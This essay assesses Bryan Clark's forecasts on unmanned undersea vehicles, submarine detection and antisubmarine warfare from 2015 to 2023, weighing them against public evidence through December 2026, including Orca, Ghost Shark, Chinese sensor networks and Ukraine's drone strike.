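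A 2016 defense law gave Clark a chance to turn these ideas into a force plan. It required three independent designs for the fleet of 2030, one each from the Navy, a federally funded research center and a nonprofit think tank, and the Pentagon chose CSBA as the think tank. In *Restoring American Seapower*, Clark, Haynes and colleagues (2017) started from the missions they expected in the 2030s instead of adjusting the existing fleet. They worked out how naval forces would fight in each region, decided which forces should be there every day, and calculated how many ships the Navy would need to keep them there. They drew on workshops and tested the result with wargames and quantitative analysis.

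In the last step, the team converted the number of ships needed overseas into a total fleet size. A ship on the Navy's usual cycle is deployed about 19 percent of the time, so keeping one overseas requires about five (1 ÷ 0.19). The team then added ships to cover travel and long overhauls. Their totals therefore depend heavily on how many ships they wanted overseas, and they acknowledged that the Navy could buy fewer if China became less assertive.

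For ASW, the plan would have an unmanned surface vessel transmit low-frequency active sonar while gliders towing long lines of microphones picked up the echoes from several directions. Only the unmanned vessel would reveal itself. Other microphones on the seabed would send detections by sound to a buoy, which would radio them to commanders. Aircraft or long-range missiles would then attack, so crewed vessels would spend less time near the enemy. When defending ships, the aircraft could suppress submarines with many cheap torpedoes that were unlikely to hit.

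The division of work near enemy coasts closely follows Clark's 2015 argument. Large UUVs would lay mobile mines, launch small aircraft to jam radars, and fire cruise missiles at fixed targets ashore. Crewed submarines would fire at ships and other moving targets, using updates from aircraft launched by the UUVs. Clark and his colleagues expected UUVs to be able to carry out planned missions of this kind by the 2030s while adapting to shipping, weather and enemy defenses.

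They sorted UUVs mainly by diameter, which determines what can launch them and how much they can carry.

| Class | Diameter (inches) | Range or endurance | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-large (XLUUV) | Over 80 | Can exceed 1,500 nautical miles and 6 months | Surveillance, laying mines, launching smaller craft |
| Large (LDUUV) | 21–80 | About 30–60 days | Similar, with smaller loads |
| Medium | About 21 | Up to 1,000 nautical miles | Surveillance, or use as a weapon |
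| Small | 12–21 | Up to 800 nautical miles | Ocean surveys, possibly weapons |
| Micro | Under 6 | Up to 500 nautical miles, or about 300 hours at low power | Decoys, jamming, attacks on infrastructure |

To operate for the six months cited, an XLUUV with a range of roughly 1,500 nautical miles would have to spend most of its time waiting, since covering that distance in six months means averaging about a third of a knot. The study's example, Boeing's *Echo Voyager*, also has to raise a snorkel and run a diesel generator to recharge its batteries. While it does so, searchers have some of the same opportunities to find it that they had against diesel submarines in the Second World War.

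The proposed fleet would have 40 XLUUVs, 40 extra-large unmanned surface vessels and 14 ships to support unmanned craft. It would also have 66 attack submarines, above the Navy's requirement of 48 that Clark had cited in 2015. To reach 66, the Navy would buy 62 over 30 years instead of 44, building as many as four a year. The fleet would include 382 crewed ships, or 340 under the Navy's counting rules, and would cost about 18 percent more to build than the Navy's plan.

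This plan therefore adds UUVs without reducing the number of crewed submarines. Clark and colleagues explained that poor communications would prevent commanders from controlling unmanned craft over a wide area, and that people had to remain accountable for using weapons. They also doubted that an unmanned vehicle would deter an enemy as well as a crewed ship, since the unmanned vehicle would be easier to disable or tamper with.

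In 2015 Clark recommended fitting the extra payload section to every submarine in the next batch of the Virginia class. The plan instead fits it to only half of them, as the Navy intended. Surface ships, aircraft and UUVs would carry out more of the missile strikes, and simpler submarines would leave the shipyards more capacity to build four a year. The plan therefore favors having more submarines over making each one better able to act as an underwater aircraft carrier.

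### The 2020 plan for unmanned ASW

After moving to the Hudson Institute, Clark proposed a larger role for unmanned craft. *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage*, a Hudson report he wrote with Seth Cropsey and Timothy Walton in September 2020, begins with the limits of the Navy's method for tracking foreign submarines. The Navy used several patrol aircraft and destroyers to track each one, then sometimes handed the tracking over to an American submarine. This worked when few foreign submarines were at sea, but the Navy would run out of ships, aircraft and equipment if China or Russia sent out many at once.

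Under the new plan, seabed microphones, satellites, gliders and XLUUVs would detect submarines as they passed through straits. Medium-sized unmanned surface vessels would follow the submarines, and unmanned aircraft would help by dropping floating microphones. In wartime, the aircraft would attack with small torpedoes or depth bombs, mainly to drive the submarines off. XLUUVs with mines and heavy torpedoes would wait outside ports and straits to sink submarines.

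The authors call the division of responsibility "human command and machine control". Software would plan the searches and adjust them as information arrived. Operators would review the plans and could override them, while commanders would approve searches and direct attacks. The operators and commanders might be in a patrol aircraft, on a ship or in the United States.

This arrangement avoids much of the communication problem that Clark described in 2015, because most of the tracking and much of the shooting moves to craft on or above the surface, where radio works. Submerged XLUUVs with torpedoes are the exception, since a commander would still need to reach them in time through the same slow links. *US Navy Should Turn to Unmanned Systems to Track and Destroy Submarines*, a Hudson Institute opinion piece from April 2020, supports arming unmanned vehicles partly on the grounds that they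 already launched lethal weapons under human supervision. Craft on the surface and in the air are also easier for an enemy to find, particularly near its own coast, and the 2017 study had warned that an enemy could disable unmanned vehicles more easily.

The cost comparison covers one month of operations in scenarios involving China and Russia, in which submarines try to reach the open ocean through straits in the western Pacific or through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Clark and his co-authors estimated the forces the Navy would need to detect and track the submarines, then compared the cost of buying and operating those forces under the old and new methods. They concluded that savings in operating costs could pay for the unmanned force in less than a year of sustained antisubmarine warfare.

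The calculation behind such a claim is simple. If the unmanned force costs P to buy and U a month to operate, and the crewed force costs C a month, the Navy recovers its money after

P ÷ (C − U) months

But the Navy saves C only if it stops paying it. The report proposes keeping the destroyers, submarines and patrol aircraft and using them elsewhere, where they would still need crews, fuel and maintenance. The added capacity for other missions may be worth having, but the Navy's budget would not fall by C. The payback period also assumes sustained operations, so savings would accumulate more slowly in a year with fewer of them.

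A second proposal avoids this difficulty by giving a direct price. The authors calculated that the Navy could afford the whole set of unmanned sensors, vehicles and expendable equipment if it bought one fewer frigate, destroyer and attack submarine over several years. They conceded that shipbuilders might have good reasons to object.

*Just Claim It*, a 2020 post on the blog Navy Matters, objected that the military was handing major parts of combat to unmanned craft without any proof of concept. Its pseudonymous author relied on a news story and had not seen the report. But the report acknowledges that navies were not yet using some of the technologies in the way it proposes, and it allows 5 to 10 years to mature them and bring them into service.

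## How the forecasts have fared, 2016 to December 2026

Clark's only near-term deadline passed in January 2017. Most of his other forecasts have no date, so for those the table shows how things stood in December 2026. It also includes later forecasts from his 2015 interview on Australian television and his 2016 article on undersea cables.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large UUVs operate for one to two months | January 2017 | Not met on time |
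| UUVs run for months without refueling | Mid-2026 | Not knowable from public sources |
| UUVs replace crewed submarines in missions near hostile shores | None | Not met, on public evidence |
| UUVs cost less than crewed submarines | None | Met per vehicle, unproven per mission |
| Crewed submarines become hosts for UUVs | None | Not met beyond small-scale use |
| Submarines grow considerably larger than the Virginia class | Next generation | Too early to judge |
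| Battle networks link undersea sensors and weapons | None | Partly met, performance not knowable |
| A new method replaces passive sonar as the main one | 2050, later "by the 2020s" | Not met so far |
| American submarines lose safe access to some coasts | 2025 to 2035 | Not knowable from public sources |

### Large unmanned vehicles

Three months before the January 2017 deadline, the Navy was still trying to get its LDUUV into the water by fiscal year 2019, Clark told Lunquist (2016) in the trade magazine article *Displaced*. Boeing's larger *Echo Voyager*, which the company said could stay out for months, did not begin sea trials until mid-2017.

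Alan Beam, a retired captain who had managed UUV research at DARPA, explained the difficulty to Lunquist. Small battery-powered vehicles lasted hours or a few days, so longer missions needed a bigger hull. But size helps less than one might expect. If engineers double every dimension of a UUV, it can hold about eight times as much battery, but it also has about four times as much surface dragging through the water. At a constant speed, and ignoring the power that its electronics use,

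endurance ∝ energy ÷ drag ∝ D³ ÷ D² = D

where D is the diameter. Going from 21 inches, the width of a torpedo tube, to 84 inches would therefore stretch three days to about twelve. To last for months, a vehicle also needs a fuel cell or a diesel engine, and Beam thought that would probably make it too big for a submarine to carry.

The Navy wanted the LDUUV, later named Snakehead, to have long endurance and fit its submarines. Companies were preparing to bid for the work when the Navy gave it to one of its own laboratories, which Clark thought would speed up the program. The Navy launched the first Snakehead in February 2022 but asked to end the program within months, partly because the design did not match the equipment on the submarines that would carry it. Clark called Snakehead "now-canceled" in Defense News in August 2023. In an article for the Hudson Institute, he called it "now-paused"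 and suggested restarting it with a commercial vehicle.

Clark's 2016 view of the LDUUV has held up better than his 2015 one. He told Lunquist that the LDUUV would be a niche capability, too big and expensive for the Navy to buy by the dozen, and that UUVs would tend to become either very small or very large.

The Navy's very large vehicle, Boeing's Orca, also arrived late. Boeing planned to deliver the first of five by December 2020 and the rest by the end of 2022. The Government Accountability Office found in *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (2022) that the program was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original estimate. It faulted the Navy for letting Boeing start building the vehicles without first showing that it was ready. Boeing delivered the first, a test vehicle, in December 2023.

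Those figures imply a total of about $620 million, or $124 million per Orca, including development. A Virginia-class submarine costs more than $4 billion, so Clark was right about the price of a single vehicle. But according to Clark's Hudson article, the Navy plans to use Orca mainly for laying mines, which is one of a submarine's many jobs.

Australia's experience suggests that management caused much of Orca's delay. The Australian government presented the first prototype of Ghost Shark, an XLUUV made by the American company Anduril, in April 2024, according to *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026). By October 2026, production vehicles were reaching the Australian navy "at an increasing rate" from a factory less than a year old, according to *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Defence Ministers, 2026). The ministers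 put the fleet's cost at 1.7 billion Australian dollars but did not say how many vehicles the navy had received or how long one can stay at sea. The comparison is rough because Ghost Shark and Orca had to meet different requirements.

In 2015, Clark proposed launching small aircraft from UUVs near an enemy's coast. He expected the aircraft to scout or jam radars and send target information directly to a submarine or strike aircraft nearby. A submerged American submarine had already launched a small aircraft of this kind in 2013. The uncrewed submarine Ghost Shark now carries such aircraft among its payloads, along with sea mines and supply caches. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video that shows a launcher with 12 tubes and two masts that the vehicle can raise. Ghost Fleet Journal cautions that showing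 a payload does not prove that it works repeatedly in operations.

Sutton (2026), in *China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership*, describes two competing submarine drone designs that China has tested off Hainan. They are 35 and 45 meters long and roughly six to eight times the overall size of Orca. He thinks they are probably meant for long-range combat, possibly as far away as the US west coast. China has not declared the program, and he infers the vehicles' purpose largely from satellite images.

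The slow programs and rigid test plans that Clark warned about in 2015 therefore explain part of the American record, but not all of it. Better management might have matched Snakehead to its submarines sooner, but it would not have removed the conflict between endurance and size. Building a large UUV also does not show that commanders trust it to replace a crewed submarine near a hostile shore. Public sources describe no such vehicle attacking ships or land targets there. Intelligence missions are harder to judge because a navy would have good reason to keep them secret.

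### Submarines as hosts

The naval author Norman Polmar told Lunquist that by 2016 the US Navy had run three formal programs for submarine-launched vehicles without much success. In 2025 the Navy announced that the attack submarine USS *Delaware* had launched and recovered a UUV through a torpedo tube during a deployment to Europe.

This was useful progress, because it let a submarine use the vehicle without divers or a special shelter on deck. But the sorties lasted only about six to ten hours. In ten hours at 5 knots, the UUV could go no more than 25 nautical miles from the submarine and return, but Clark's 2015 concept had submarines waiting about 200 nautical miles offshore.

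China appears to be using surface ships as hosts instead. Sutton reports that a Shanghai shipyard is building a vessel with 12 vertical arms that lower a large cradle beneath the hull. He estimates that its hangar could hold four of the giant UUVs. In October 2026, *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway 2026) reported a smaller version from another yard. A surface ship has room for big vehicles and can maintain them between missions, but it is much easier for an enemy to spot than a submarine is.

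Clark has moved in the same direction, retreating considerably from the idea of the submarine as an underwater aircraft carrier. He wrote in Defense News that "most of these vehicles should be launched by someone else", because carrying them would leave a submarine less room for weapons and make it easier to detect. He suggested launching small and medium UUVs from shore, aircraft or unmarked ships. Submarines would mainly carry medium UUVs for finding a path through minefields.

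Navy plans offer some support for the forecast that submarines would grow. The Congressional Budget Office, in *An Analysis of the Navy's 2025 Shipbuilding Plan* (2025), estimated that the next attack submarine would displace about 10,100 tons submerged. That is more than the original Virginia class, at 7,800 tons, but slightly less than Virginia-class submarines with the extra payload section, at about 10,200 tons. By early 2025 the Navy had postponed buying the first of the new class from 2035 to 2040, so the forecast can't be tested for many years.

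### Detection

Low-frequency active sonar has spread much as Clark expected. He wrote in 2023, without giving test results, that China had capable versions on its Type 056 corvettes, and that ships or unmanned surface vessels could now tow sonars that can find submarines 100 miles away or more.

Tom Stefanick, who doubted in 1988 that non-acoustic detection would soon work, provides some independent support. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) writes that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines and that active sonar has become increasingly important. Nuclear submarines are so hard for one another to hear that they occasionally collide. He also argues that better signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter submarines, because a more sensitive detector produces more false alarms and both the background noise and the path of the sound keep changing.

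Passive sonar has improved too. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offers better detection, a gain he calls evolutionary. If he is right, the rapid growth in computing that Clark forecast has so far mainly helped passive sonar, which Clark expected it to replace.

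Others are more hopeful about non-acoustic methods. According to a 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, radar satellites can detect ripples and temperature differences that a submarine causes at the surface, and magnetic sensors are becoming less limited in range. But detecting such an effect in good conditions is much easier than following a slow, deep submarine, which barely disturbs the surface. Nobody has yet shown publicly that navies can rely on these methods to find and track an uncooperative submarine.

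### The dispute over transparent oceans

The most direct case for transparency came from the Australian National University in 2020. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether advances in science would expose ballistic-missile submarines by the 2050s. They broke the question into smaller ones, judged how reliable the evidence on each was, and combined the answers in software that intelligence analysts use to estimate probabilities. They concluded that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent in most circumstances, and that progress in hiding submarines would only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

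ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) acknowledges that its model was "inherently subjective" and that the team expected to adjust the probabilities. The report assessed broad fields of science instead of particular sensors. That makes sense for a forecast 30 years ahead, but the conclusion can then depend on inventions nobody has made yet.

Sanchez looked at specific technologies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a threat to ballistic-missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. His approach is better for assessing sensors already proposed, but it could miss a new one. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because an attacker would have to find and track several of them at once, despite decoys and jamming, throughout a long crisis.

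Much of the disagreement with Clark disappears once the area of sea is taken into account. American ballistic-missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, according to Stefanick. A sonar with a range of 100 miles, or 161 kilometers, covers at best

π × 161² ≈ 81,000 square kilometers

Covering 20 million square kilometers with no gaps or overlap would take about 250 such sonars operating continuously. The South China Sea, at roughly 3.5 million square kilometers, would take about 43, and China can protect them with aircraft and ships based nearby. Real coverage would be patchier, but the larger area would still need far more sonars.

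Stefanick's argument supports Clark's forecast about coasts because new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. They should therefore help China and Russia defend their own missile submarines before they help anyone hunt distant ones. That makes the waters near Chinese and Russian coasts more dangerous for American attack submarines. The United States had 50 attack submarines at the end of fiscal year 2022, compared with 96 in 1985.

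China has gone furthest toward the kind of battle network Clark described. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned five-layer system running from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and ocean data in real time during a joint anti-submarine exercise. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

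None of this shows how often the network finds an American submarine. Clark wrote in 2023 that China's announcements of new detection technology were "probably more hype than hardware". Satellites can photograph a new ship or a sonar on a corvette's stern, but outsiders cannot see the sonar's detection range, its false alarms or how many submarines it has missed. China has reason to exaggerate its successes to deter American crews, but also to hide a method that really works. The US Navy would not want to reveal that China had tracked one of its submarines.

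### Underwater drones in the war with Russia

In December 2025 Ukraine claimed the first successful attack on a submarine by an underwater drone. The Security Service of Ukraine announced in *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk (video)* that Sub Sea Baby drones had critically damaged an Improved Kilo-class submarine in port. It valued the submarine at about $400 million.

There is strong evidence of an explosion but weaker evidence of damage. Russia's Black Sea Fleet acknowledged the attack but denied that it had harmed any vessel, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025). Plunkett and Barton (2025), in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, observed that the submarine lies just to the left of the blast in the Ukrainian images. The drone does not appear in the video,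 and TWZ could not independently verify that Ukraine had used one (*Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, 2025).

Even if the whole Ukrainian account is correct, the strike tests only a small part of Clark's forecast. The submarine was tied up at a known berth, so the drone did not need to search for it with sonar. Its main problem was navigating a crowded harbor. Clark already thought in 2015 that UUVs could attack fixed targets like this one, but he had doubts about moving targets at sea. The strike does support his view that commanders will take greater risks when no crew is aboard.

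Surface drones have had a larger effect in this war. TWZ credits them with helping to drive the Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to Novorossiysk, where Ukraine attacked the submarine. This fits Clark's older argument about suppression, since even ships that the drones never hit had to move. Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, concluded that Ukrainian surface drones had almost certainly carried out an attack on a Russian warship at Benghazi, Libya, that drew attention in November 2026. Unlike submerged UUVs, surface drones can stay in radio contact with their operators.

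### Clark's revision in 2023

In the Hudson Institute's *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023), Clark and Timothy Walton argue that better defenses could keep American submarines from sinking a Chinese invasion fleet or tracking Russian missile submarines, and they propose a new approach for the American submarines. A bastion is an area of sea near home that a country defends heavily, often to protect its missile submarines.

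The report keeps Clark's 2015 view that stealth based on silence is losing value. It also applies his lesson from the world wars to US submarines. A submarine that fires missiles or torpedoes gives away its position, and Chinese aircraft and ships can then attack it. Clark expects the submarine will usually survive, but it may spend the rest of the battle evading attack. He compares this with American air forces over Vietnam, which diverted about a third of their strike formations to deal with surface-to-air missiles that were effective only about 2 percent of the time.

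In 2015 Clark proposed that the submarine stay back and send UUVs forward. By 2023 he wanted it to fight its way in with help from unmanned craft. Large UUVs would first map the enemy's seabed sensors, because finding them during a battle would be nearly impossible. Small UUVs would then imitate a submarine's sounds or make enough noise to mask the real one, while other unmanned craft destroyed sensors. The submarine would also need weapons to stop incoming torpedoes, so that it could stay and fight instead of fleeing. Clark had discussed decoys and jamming in 2015 as ways to hide, but in 2023 they became central to his plan. He told The Washington Times (2023) that submarines would depend on "a team of noisy, uncrewed systems".

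If one submarine enters an area with nine convincing decoys and the defenders have time to attack three contacts, they have a 30 percent chance of choosing the submarine. That advantage disappears if they can tell the decoys from the submarine, for example by using active sonar to check whether a contact is the size of a submarine. A sudden burst of noise would also warn them that an operation had begun. Clark argues that China and Russia have relatively few forces for responding to contacts, but that could change more quickly than the US Navy can replace its submarines.

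The National Interest's *Time to Reinvent the U.S. Navy's Submarine Force to Fight China* welcomed the report and noted that Clark and Walton did not repeat the earlier claim about transparent seas. Clark had rejected that claim before Congress in October 2015 and did so again in 2023. The article mainly criticized the report for paying too little attention to culture. The officers with the most authority over submarines have spent their careers learning to be silent, and under the plan they would have to rely on noise and on other people's vehicles.

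Clark and Walton thought the Navy could deploy new systems of this kind within five years, by mid-2028. Several of the vehicles they had in mind were still in development in 2023, and the Navy had already stopped work on Snakehead, the one best suited to mapping the sensors.
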